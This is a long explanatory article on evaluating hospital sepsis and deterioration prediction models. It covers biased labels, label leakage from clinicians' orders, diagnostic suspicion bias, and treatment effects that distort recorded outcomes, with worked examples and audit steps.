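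Unsuspected, untreated sepsis is labeled "no sepsis", which distorts both training and testing. Training on these cases lowers the scores of similar patients. During testing, any alert for such a patient counts as a false alarm, so a model that catches unsuspected sepsis will have a lower PPV than an otherwise identical model that misses it.

Diabetes is a close parallel, because many people who have it have never had a blood test. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* describes work with an organisation that wanted to find people with high blood sugar and offer them diet and exercise programmes. The common approach is to train a model on the whole population, which treats everyone without a test result as normal. This organisation trained its model only on people who had a result, then applied it to everybody. It planned to send home testing kits to the people with the highest predicted risk who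 had never had a test. In early results, the model identified disproportionate numbers of patients of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

The kits are essential to the design because tested and untested people may differ in ways that the records don't show. The model's predictions for untested people are therefore guesses until somebody tests them. The nearest equivalent for sepsis is to have clinicians look closely at patients for whom nobody ordered a culture.

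### Billing codes

A label based on diagnosis codes instead of antibiotic orders still depends on a doctor having recognised the illness and written it down, even though hospitals assign the codes after discharge, when the whole chart is available. The playbook adds that the chance of getting a code varies with the quality of the doctor, the hospital's billing practices and the patient's insurance.

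Discharge codes also do not record when an illness began. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, built models for two German hospitals to predict sepsis, delirium (sudden confusion, common in older patients) and acute kidney injury. They used discharge codes to label sepsis and delirium, so they could not distinguish an alert that came before sepsis from one that came a day after the diagnosis. They counted any alert during the stay as a detection and judged the models on the data available at its end. The sepsis models scored AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.98, which shows that they could recognise a septic patient by the time of discharge, but not whether they could have warned anybody beforehand.

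Coding practice can also change over time, even when the patients do not. At one of the hospitals, recorded delirium was much rarer in the early years, then rose as staff made a large effort to recognise and treat it. The researchers discarded that hospital's data from before 2017 because they suspected that many earlier cases had gone unlabelled. In later years, the predicted probabilities drifted away from the observed rates for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, whose label came from laboratory values. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that coding practice explains the difference, though they did not test this.

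A shifting label can make a useless alert appear to save lives. For example, suppose a hospital codes 100 patients as septic and 20 of them die. After it introduces an alert, staff become more watchful and also code 50 milder cases, two of whom would have died anyway. The death rate among coded patients falls from 20% to about 15% (22 of 150), although the alert has saved no one. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier study of the first Epic model. That study identified patients by billing code and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the alert was introduced.

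### Intensive care transfers and composite outcomes

Transfer to intensive care is a convenient label for deterioration because it has a time stamp and needs no diagnosis, but the British transfer study showed that the number of free beds affects who is transferred. The transfer can also come hours after the patient became visibly ill, because ward staff may have tried other treatments and waited for a bed. An alert six hours before the transfer looks like an early warning in the data, even though the nurse may have called for help two hours before the alert.

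Transfers also have many causes, including breathing failure, infection, heart failure, bleeding and abnormal heart rhythms, and some are planned in advance. Each cause has its own signs. For example, a falling blood count suggests bleeding but predicts breathing failure poorly. A model trained on all transfers together will learn mostly about the most common causes, and it can have a respectable overall AUROC even if it rarely detects bleeding.

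Clinicians can fix some of this by reading the charts of transferred patients, recording the reason for each transfer and removing the planned ones. The work is slow but manageable, since only a small share of ward patients go to intensive care. Developers can then report how well a model predicts transfers for each reason, or train a separate model for each. Separate models have fewer examples to learn from, and someone has to decide how to present several scores to a busy nurse.

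A developer can also combine outcomes, so that a patient counts as deteriorating after a transfer, a cardiac arrest or a death on the ward. This composite includes patients who died without reaching intensive care. But if a year's data contain 80 transfers, 15 deaths and 5 arrests, a model that predicted every transfer and none of the deaths or arrests would have a sensitivity of 80%. And if the deaths include people who had chosen comfort care, the model will learn to flag patients whom a rapid response nurse has no reason to visit. Both problems are visible only if the developer reports each outcome separately.

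Composite labels work better when clinicians choose the components. US emergency departments commonly sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which relies partly on how many resources a nurse expects the patient to use, and resource use varies with race and insurance. The team behind the playbook worked with one hospital and asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes. Measured against this list, the index was much better at catching critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients. The list still relies on recorded diagnoses, but the doctors and nurses chose the conditions because they are urgent, whereas most composites consist of whatever events the database time-stamps.

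### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Changing the label changes the list of patients. It also changes how good a model appears to be, as Dutta and colleagues found with the second version of Epic's sepsis model. They collected the model's scores at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham between March and August 2024 and kept them hidden from staff. About two-thirds of the 198,494 encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. They then compared the same scores with the three definitions of sepsis, each written for a different purpose.

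Sepsis-3 is the usual choice in research, and the hospitals had trained the model on it. It dates the onset of sepsis from the first culture or antibiotic. The Adult Sepsis Event, or ASE, is the CDC's definition for tracking sepsis nationally. It requires a culture, organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment, so it excludes many patients who got a dose or two as a precaution. SEP-1 is the basis of the government's quality measure for hospitals. Dutta and colleagues used a version that a computer can apply, which dates onset from when the patient has organ dysfunction and at least two general signs of inflammation. That time depends less on a doctor's suspicion, but it still depends on staff taking the measurements and ordering the blood tests.

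Besides the AUROC, Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is another name for PPV, and recall is another name for sensitivity. As the alert threshold falls, sensitivity rises and precision usually drops. The AUPRC is roughly the average precision across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of patients who have the condition. The last column of the table shows the model's AUPRC divided by that share.

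| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 | 13 times |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 | 8 times |
| ASE | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 | 6 times |

The model ranks patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts are most often right under Sepsis-3. This can happen because precision falls when cases are rarer, as on the ward of 1,000, while the AUROC is unaffected. Suppose there are 10,000 encounters and the alert threshold catches 80% of cases under either definition. Under SEP-1 there are 120 cases, so the model catches 96. If it wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it raises 988 false alarms and its precision is 8.9%. Under Sepsis-3 there are 290 cases, so it catches 232. Even if it wrongly flags 15% of everyone else, raising 1,457 false alarms, its precision is higher, at 13.7%.

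Frequency explains only part of the difference in precision between definitions. ASE cases are more common than SEP-1 cases, but the model is less precise on them because it ranks them much worse. Dividing precision by the rate expected from guessing removes most of the effect of frequency, and the definitions then rank in the same order as they do by AUROC. According to the paper's summary, performance was highest for Sepsis-3. This is true of precision, but a vendor could just as truthfully quote the AUROC of 0.94 for SEP-1.

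The choice of label also determines which patients count as septic. Among 9,704 admissions after planned operations, 210 met Sepsis-3, 199 met ASE and 55 met SEP-1. A hospital worried about infections on its surgical wards would leave out most of the cases that the other two definitions identify if it used SEP-1. Among emergency visits that ended without admission, 374 patients met Sepsis-3 and six met ASE. Some of the 374 may have moved to another hospital, but others may have gone home with an infection that was never very dangerous.

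Those emergency visits also inflate the model's AUROC, because it is easy to rank a very sick inpatient above someone who went home the same evening. When Dutta and colleagues looked only at patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC fell to 0.84 for SEP-1, 0.75 for Sepsis-3 and 0.69 for ASE.

The amount of warning also depends on the label. The median warning was 4.5 hours for SEP-1, 3.4 for Sepsis-3 and 1.4 for ASE, at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for each definition. But the definitions date onset from different events. The median time from arrival to onset was 5.8 hours under SEP-1 and 1.7 hours under ASE, so ASE left much less time for an early alert. These figures don't show whether the model identified sepsis before the doctors did, which Dutta and colleagues examined separately.

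Death rates help show which definition picks out the most dangerous illness. In hospital, 21.9% of SEP-1 patients and 18.7% of ASE patients died. For Sepsis-3, the paper reports a death rate of 14.2%, but it also lists 519 deaths among 5,832 patients, which is 8.9%. Either rate is the lowest of the three, which fits a definition that includes more mild or doubtful cases. Sepsis-3 could still be the right label, because patients with milder illness may be the ones whom early treatment can still help.

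### Auditing a label

Hospitals already hold most of the data they would need to repeat the label-swap experiment, or to compare definitions as Dutta and colleagues did. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* stresses that software cannot do all of this work, because an automatic check compares a model only with its existing label. A person has to state the goal and find another way to measure it. The steps below adapt the playbook to ward alerts.

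1. List the candidate labels. Next to each, write what the hospital wants to predict, what the column actually records, who or what creates the entry, and which patients it is likely to miss. If the hospital is buying a finished model, it may have to press the vendor for the label. The playbook describes a team whose members knew only that their software predicted "risk", until somebody found in the promotional material that it predicted cost.

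2. Have clinicians review a sample of charts, including many patients whom the label counts as healthy. A purely random sample will find very few errors. In the invented ward of 1,000, where four of the 970 patients labelled healthy had unrecognised sepsis, a random 100 of those charts would have only about a 35% chance of including even one of the four. It is better to oversample patients who died, went to intensive care or had very abnormal blood tests without a sepsis label, then weight the results to reflect the whole ward. Two clinicians should read each chart without seeing the label or the model's score, and the hospital should record how often they disagree. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen records to confirm that their computer queries and definitions worked as intended. If they drew these from all encounters, they would expect about one case of sepsis, far too few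 to show whom a definition misses. Reviewers also cannot see what nobody measured. (A later review, while the model runs silently on live patients, can look at its actual alerts.)

3. Compare who each label would flag. Train the same kind of model on each candidate, with the same inputs, and set every threshold so that the number of alerts matches what staff can handle. Then look at the patients on whom the models disagree. How many had the condition according to the chart reviewers, and how many were already getting treatment? Overall accuracy will not answer this, because Obermeyer and colleagues' models looked similar on accuracy while selecting very different people.

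4. Check goal outcomes at the threshold, by subgroup. The playbook recommends a graph with the model's score along the bottom and a measure of the goal up the side, with a separate line for each group of patients. If the lines separate at the threshold, one group has to be sicker than another to get the same help. For a ward alert, the hospital should also count the missed cases below the threshold in each group. Race, age, sex, language and type of ward are all worth checking, and small groups may need several years of data. It is important to use the reviewers' findings, or several outcomes with different weaknesses, in place of the training label. Dutta and colleagues' model had a Sepsis-3 AUROC of 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients, which sounds reassuring. The recorded rate of sepsis was also lower among Black patients, at 2.1% against 3.3%. They may have had less sepsis,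 perhaps because they were younger, or doctors may have missed more of it, and a label that needs a doctor's suspicion cannot tell these apart.

5. Retrain the model on a better label, or reject it. Retraining can be simple, as when Optum's developers kept everything but the label, and removing race from the inputs is no substitute for it. The new model then has to go through steps 3 and 4 again, because a better label is still a stand-in. If the records contain nothing closer to the goal, the hospital can collect new data, as the diabetes project did with its testing kits. If it can't, or if the vendor will not change the label, the playbook's advice is to suspend the model or stop using it. The hospital should decide before step 2 what result would lead to that, such as chart reviewers finding that the label misses more than a fifth of treatable cases, because it will be harder to agree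 on a limit after the software has been paid for.

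## Testing whether the model only repeats what clinicians already suspect

Even a model trained on a good label can produce useless alerts, because it can score well by picking out patients whom staff already suspect of having the condition. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish man at 2 p.m. and thinks he may have sepsis. At 2:05 she orders blood cultures and a lactate test, which measures a substance that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. At 2:10 she orders antibiotics. At 2:15 the model updates his score, using all three orders as inputs. In its training data, patients with such orders had sepsis far more often than other patients, so his score jumps and an alert appears. At 4 p.m. a blood test shows that his kidneys are failing, and he now meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation would record a correct prediction, made an hour and 45 minutes early, although the doctor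 learned nothing from it.

This is *label leakage*, in which a model uses inputs that already reveal the label. Developers routinely check for a related mistake, in which a model uses information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code or a note written the next day. That check would not catch the 2:15 alert, because the orders were already in the record. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that a model can use only data with valid time stamps and still depend on a doctor having become suspicious first.

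Other outcomes have the same problem. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's death as staff disconnect the ventilator, after the family has decided to withdraw care. It suggests using the first contact with palliative care as the outcome, so that the model must predict before that decision.

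Clinicians' actions alone carry a lot of information. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were more likely to be alive three years later than patients whose normal counts came from tests at unusual hours. The timing probably matters because doctors tend to order a blood test at 3 a.m. when they are worried about the patient.

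Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues then trained models on billing records from 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals. The records listed what staff did on the first day, such as a heart tracing or a dose of aspirin, but contained no vital signs, test results or notes. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records. The figures were 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days, and 0.82 and 0.86 for stays of a week or more. The comparison is loose, because the published model came from only two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data. Demographic and provider details accounted for much of the performance, so not all of it came from doctors' suspicions. But a high AUROC doesn't prove that a model has found something in the patient's condition that staff had missed.

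A model that relies on staff behaviour can still help rank patients whom doctors are already worried about, but it can also confuse those doctors. If a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal, the doctor may rule the condition out while the model still rates the patient as high-risk because the test was ordered.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input. Its developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, whose team at the university tested the model, said the model predicted "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

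Singh, Andrew Wong and others published that test in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and used a definition of sepsis closer to those of the CDC and Medicare. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model's sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model correctly flagged only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of everyone with sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

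Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then examined when the model's correct predictions came. They studied 77,582 stays at the same medical center between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each stay they took the model's highest score, first over the whole stay and then only up to the time the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A third analysis also excluded scores that came after staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. They treated the first of these orders as the point when staff acted on a suspicion.

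| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Researchers usually evaluate sepsis models as in the second row, using only predictions made before the official onset. But in 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had already ordered at least one of the four items by then. Before the first order, the model ranked patients no better than guessing and flagged only one in five of those who developed sepsis.

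The results also depend on which order marks the cut-off. The AUROC was 0.61 before the first order for fluids but 0.53 before the first blood culture. It was 0.55 before the first treatment (antibiotics or fluids) and 0.49 before the first test (lactate or blood culture). Kamran and colleagues take the larger fall before tests as a sign that the model was benefiting from doctors' intuition. They add that tests tend to come earlier than treatments, and earlier prediction is harder for any model.

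Having less data earlier on could account for much of the fall in performance, so Kamran and colleagues tried to control for it. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the time of the first order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. The researchers divided patients into five groups by the number of orders available. In every group, the model did worse before that first order than before the criteria were met, though the gap shrank as the number of orders rose.

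A simple comparison model used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no information about current orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. More than half of the Epic model's decline therefore also occurred in a model without access to orders. The remaining 0.06 is consistent with the Epic model relying on orders, but it is a rough estimate because vital signs and nursing scores can also reflect suspicion, since nurses check patients they are worried about more often.

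The time available for scoring may also have affected the result. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, long enough for more than 250 scores at one every 20 minutes. Half of those with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, when they could have had at most about 15 scores. Unless the scores of patients without sepsis are cut off at a similar point, those patients have many more chances to reach a high maximum, which could explain why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5. Tuttle and colleagues describe the opposite distortion in their data, where short stays among patients without sepsis made the second Epic model look better. Yang and colleagues warn for similar reasons that the size of such a fall in AUROC does not measure how much a model relies on clinicians' judgement.

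Whether the model lacked orders or time matters less to a hospital than the fact that its scores were of little use until staff had acted. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said only that her team suspected some of the inputs encoded clinicians' suspicions. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found little warning in two county emergency departments, where the model's sensitivity was 14.7% and the median warning time was zero minutes.

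### The second version

The rebuilt Epic model did much better on this test in the four-system study by Wong and colleagues. They moved the cut-off from the time the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria to the time of the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, whenever that order came earlier.

| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 | AUROC before clinician recognition | Median warning before recognition |
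|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The warning times cover only patients whom the model correctly flagged, and they vary a lot. At Oregon, the model gave no warning before the first order for a quarter of those patients.

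The results from Mass General Brigham are harder to interpret. Dutta and colleagues also followed Kamran's method, but used a separate cutoff for each kind of order. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, they found no fall in AUROC when they kept only scores from before the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotics. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They nevertheless concluded that performance did not significantly degrade before clinical recognition under any definition of sepsis.

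The cuts at cultures and antibiotics were a weak test because Sepsis-3 onset was already the time of the first culture or antibiotic, so the cuts fell at about the point where the ordinary evaluation stopped. Under SEP-1, which does not date onset from these orders, they caused a small drop in performance. The cut at lactate was the most informative for Sepsis-3, and it caused a large drop.

However, that fall in AUROC may not come from label leakage either. The AUPRC, which reflects how often the alerts are right, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 after the lactate cut, probably because the cut changed which patients were in the analysis. If it left out people who never had a lactate test, most of them healthy enough to go home, then the remaining group had more sepsis and was harder to rank. That would raise the AUPRC and lower the AUROC even if the model never used lactate orders.

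Several other differences make it hard to compare the two versions across studies. Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients, while both 2026 studies included many emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and such visits inflate the AUROC. The definition of sepsis also differed. Hospitals had retrained the second version on their own records, whereas Epic had developed the first without any data from Michigan.

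Staff in Wong and colleagues' study could see the alerts, which further complicates the results. An alert might lead a nurse to request a lactate test, and the analysis would then show the model ahead of the clinician. Hospitals want alerts to prompt testing when a patient has sepsis, but an alert could also prompt cultures and antibiotics that help a doubtful case meet the definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated accuracy, but point out that the rate of recorded sepsis did not change and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff.

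The best evidence of improvement comes from Wong and colleagues' study, which used both versions of the model to score the same patients. The second version performed better both before clinicians recognized sepsis and before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. It probably identifies some patients before staff act, which the first version largely failed to do at Michigan. It may still be affected by label leakage, since its inputs still include medications and procedures.

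### When a missing test looks like good news

If ordering a test raises a patient's score, not ordering one can lower it. In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) describe how this can hurt patients. Suppose nobody suspects that the woman on the surgical ward has sepsis, so nobody orders a lactate test. The model has learned that patients without a lactate result rarely have sepsis, so it gives her a low score. Her nurse sees the score, feels reassured and puts off testing her, which keeps the score low. Prasad and colleagues call this loop an "awareness deadlock" and call the dependence on testing that causes it *diagnostic suspicion bias*. They note that such a model would be worse than none because it reinforces the clinician's mistake.

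A model could learn that a missing lactate result is strongly associated with not having sepsis. In the emergency-department data that Prasad and colleagues used for training, 51% of patients without sepsis had no lactate result, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. They also criticise an earlier sepsis model, with a reported AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, whose developers replaced every missing value with –9,999 because this improved performance. Missing lactate results were therefore treated as impossibly low, whereas high lactate is the warning sign for sepsis. A review of 107 clinical prediction models found that none accounted for why some observations were present and others missing.

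Prasad and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using only information that staff collect from almost everyone at triage, the first assessment in an emergency department. Their "Bland Model" had nine inputs, including age, blood pressure, oxygen level and alertness. They developed it with records of 1,663 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, holding back 30% for testing. A second version, the "Essential Model", added whether the patient had a major long-term illness and three yes-or-no questions for staff to answer after the triage interview. They checked both models on 784 later patients at four hospitals.

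| Model | AUROC on held-back patients | AUROC at four hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| qSOFA, a simple bedside score | 0.63 | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Bland Model | 0.77 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Essential Model | 0.83 | 0.78 to 0.83 |

These figures are lower than those of many published sepsis models, but none of the performance depends on a doctor having ordered a test. A 24-input version did no better than the Essential Model on the held-back patients.

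At a low threshold, the Essential Model had an average sensitivity of 79%, a specificity of 67% and a PPV of 52%. The PPV would likely be much lower in a real emergency department, because the researchers deliberately added patients likely to have sepsis. If 3% of patients had sepsis and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the PPV would be about 7%. Chart reviewers also answered the questions from triage notes, so the study didn't test how the questions perform when nurses answer them at the desk.

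Prasad and colleagues suggest that a model of this kind could prompt staff to consider a lactate test or to repeat the vital signs within an hour. The model would then recommend a missing test instead of treating its absence as reassuring. A false alarm would mean an extra blood test or a few minutes of a nurse's time, and the result would give doctors, or a second model, better information.

### How to run the check

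A hospital can use its existing records to check whether a model flags a problem before staff suspect it. The best records are from a period when staff could not see the model's scores, because alerts could not have prompted any of their orders.

1. Choose the signs of suspicion before looking at any results. For sepsis, these might be the first order for a blood culture, lactate test or antibiotic, or the first note that mentions a possible infection. Use the time of the order, because the result or the first dose can come much later. Leave out orders that do not reflect suspicion, such as a lactate test that every new patient gets or antibiotics that surgeons give routinely before an operation.

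2. Find the earliest sign for each patient, and decide how to handle patients who have none. Wong and colleagues used the time of Sepsis-3 for them. It is also worth reporting these patients separately, since they may be the ones staff were slowest to recognise.

3. Cut the data at that time. If the hospital has stored the model's live scores, it can discard those that came later. Otherwise it has to rescore each patient using only what staff could have seen at the time. A blood sample taken at noon may not have a visible result until 3 p.m., and the final database may contain corrections that nobody had made yet.

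4. Recalculate the AUROC, sensitivity and PPV at the threshold the hospital plans to use. Give patients with and without sepsis similar lengths of time in which to reach a high score. Then run a simple vital-signs model on the same cut data, as Kamran and colleagues did, to see how much of any fall comes from predicting earlier.

5. Count the patients whom the model flagged before staff acted, and by how long. On the invented ward of 1,000, the model flags 18 of the 30 patients with sepsis. Suppose staff had already placed an order for 10 of the 18, and another three alerts came only a few minutes before the order. The model gave useful warning for five patients, so its sensitivity for the hospital's purpose is about 17%, not 60%.

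6. Repeat the analysis with a different sign of suspicion. In Kamran and colleagues' data, the choice of sign moved the AUROC from 0.47 to 0.61. If a model looks useful with one reasonable choice and useless with another, the hospital doesn't yet know whether it is ahead of the staff.

*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (Brann, Sterling and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the count in step 5. It reports the share of sepsis cases that its models flagged before anyone ordered antibiotics, including cases with no antibiotic order in the first 12 hours. It also reports performance separately for patients with sepsis who had neither a blood culture nor a nurse's sepsis screening order within 30 minutes of triage.

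Each hospital needs to repeat the check, because a model that depends on clinicians' orders will work differently where staff order tests later or less often. Yang and colleagues point out that inputs may be missing most often where staff and resources are short, which is also where an early warning could help most. If a model performs well only after staff have acted, Yang and colleagues recommend using it only to sort patients staff are already concerned about.

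### What an order says about suspicion

The time of an order is an imperfect sign of when suspicion began. A doctor may worry about a patient for two hours before ordering a culture, ask the nurse to watch the patient closely, and write none of it down. An alert during those two hours would seem to precede the doctor's suspicion, even though the extra vital signs the nurse recorded might have helped trigger it. Conversely, if a nurse orders a lactate test because a protocol requires it, a useful alert an hour later will seem too late.

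Other signs of suspicion also have weaknesses. Notes may be closer to what a doctor was thinking, but doctors write them inconsistently and often late. Treatments have clear times but usually follow the first suspicion. Formal diagnoses can lag by days, because the definitions of some surgical complications are tied to a fixed day after the operation. The check can therefore show that a model's prediction came before a particular recorded action, but not that it came before staff suspected a problem.

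Yang and colleagues propose a more demanding test for developers who claim that their model detects a change before clinicians do. Reviewers read each patient's record as it stood at set times, without seeing the model's scores or what happened later, and judge whether the patient had visibly departed from the expected course. Suppose they answer no for 6 a.m. and yes for noon, and staff placed the first order at 6 p.m. An alert at 3 p.m. came after the change was recognisable but before staff acted on it. An alert at 5 a.m. was a forecast, because reviewers still saw no departure at 6 a.m. An alert at 9 a.m. could be either, because the reviews don't show when between 6 a.m. and noon the change became recognisable.

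This takes a lot of clinicians' time, and Yang and colleagues present it as a proposal without results from patients. But it can identify someone who is getting worse without relying on an order. If nobody ever suspected a patient's sepsis, she has no first order and, under Sepsis-3, no sepsis label, so a check based on first orders can't show that the model found her.

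## Accounting for treatment that changes the recorded outcome

Hospital staff affect the training data through the care they give as well as the tests they order. When treatment works, the record shows a good outcome and looks much like that of a patient who was never in danger. A model trained on such records can learn that a dangerous condition is safe. This effect of past treatment decisions on the outcomes recorded in the training data is called *decision dependency*.

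### The pneumonia studies

The model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, which Tal uses as his main example, came from a project in Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, because that is cheaper and more comfortable. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

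However, all these patients were in hospital, so the data could not show who would survive at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) applied a program that learns if-then rules to the same database and listed the same assumption as a limitation.

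The assumption can fail, as with the asthma patients, because their low death rate depended on intensive care they would not get at home. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, notes that these patients may also have reached care sooner than others.

The team could have repaired this one error. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, list three ways to do it:

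- Retrain the model without asthma patients, which leaves it with nothing to go on when one arrives.
- Delete asthma from the inputs, although the model might still pick it up through related inputs such as wheezing.
- Relabel every asthma patient as having died, which confuses getting intensive care with dying.

The team was more worried about errors that nobody had found. The neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each input, but nobody could read what the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also got unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The team chose logistic regression because, although it had also learned that asthma lowered risk, a person could see and change that weight.

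Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed data from the same 14,199 patients with a more accurate kind of model that displays the effect of each input as a graph. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect the same cause but did not confirm it. An expert can delete or redraw such a graph, but the data don't show how high the risk should be, so the expert has to decide.

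*Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to predict what will happen under the care patients usually get. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a patient's treatment.

### Recorded risk and untreated risk

This hypothetical example shows how the ranking reverses. Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary ward care and 5% under intensive care. Doctors send 90% of the patients with asthma to intensive care. Patients without asthma all get ward care, and 10% of them die.

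| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Asthma, ward care | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All patients with asthma | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |
| Patients without asthma, ward care | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A model trained on these records would give asthma patients a 6.5% risk and everyone else a 10% risk. A hospital that used the scores to send home the patients with the lowest predicted risk would start with the asthma patients, who are twice as likely as the others to die under the same care. If all 1,000 asthma patients received only ward care, 200 of them would die instead of 65, and at home the number would probably be higher.

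In the usual notation, X stands for a patient's recorded features and Y for the outcome, here 1 for death and 0 for survival. T is 1 if the patient got the intervention, here intensive care, and 0 if not. An ordinary prediction model estimates

E[Y | X],

the expected outcome for patients with features X under whatever care they got. This is an average over treated and untreated patients:

E[Y | X] = P(T=0 | X) × E[Y | X, T=0] + P(T=1 | X) × E[Y | X, T=1].

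For the asthma patients, that is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%.

Y(0) stands for the outcome a patient would have without the intervention. To decide who needs intensive care, the hospital wants to know

E[Y(0) | X],

which is 20% for the asthma patients. The records contain Y(0) only for untreated patients. The hospital also has to decide what "without the intervention" means. It is ward care in this example, but it was home treatment in the Pittsburgh project.

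### Two ways to estimate untreated risk

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, set out two formulas for estimating the outcome without intervention from ordinary records. The first is

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T=0].

In practice, the developer trains the model only on untreated patients. Of the 100 asthma patients on the ward, 20 died, so the estimate is 20%. Alternatively, the developer can train on all patients with treatment as one of the inputs, then set that input to "untreated" when scoring new patients.

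The second formula uses weights:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[wY | X],

where w is 0 for a treated patient and 1 / P(T=0 | X) for an untreated one. An asthma patient had a 10% chance of staying on the ward, so each one who did counts as ten patients. The 20 deaths count as 200 out of 1,000, which again gives 20%.

The two methods give exactly the same result here because there is only one kind of patient. They can differ when one model covers many kinds, because a model trained only on untreated patients will fit best for the kinds that doctors usually leave untreated. Weighting restores the mix of the whole population, but it can give a few patients a very large influence on the model.

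Both methods depend on the same assumptions. The hardest to defend is *conditional ignorability*, which means that among patients with the same recorded features, the decision to treat was unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. It fails when doctors act on unrecorded information. Suppose the 100 asthma patients they kept on the ward were those who looked least ill, and only eight of them died. Both methods would then estimate the untreated risk for asthma patients at 8%, still below the 10% for other patients, even though 20% of all the asthma patients would die under ward care. Conversely, if the untreated group includes people who chose comfort care only, the estimate will be too high for everyone else.

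The methods also need *overlap*, meaning that every kind of patient had some chance of going untreated. If doctors had sent 99% of the asthma patients to intensive care, only ten would remain on the ward, and one more death among them would raise the estimated death rate by ten percentage points. If doctors had sent all of them, the records would include no asthma patients who stayed on the ward, but a program would still produce an estimate by extrapolating from other kinds of patient. The 1997 pneumonia data had no overlap for the choice between hospital and home.

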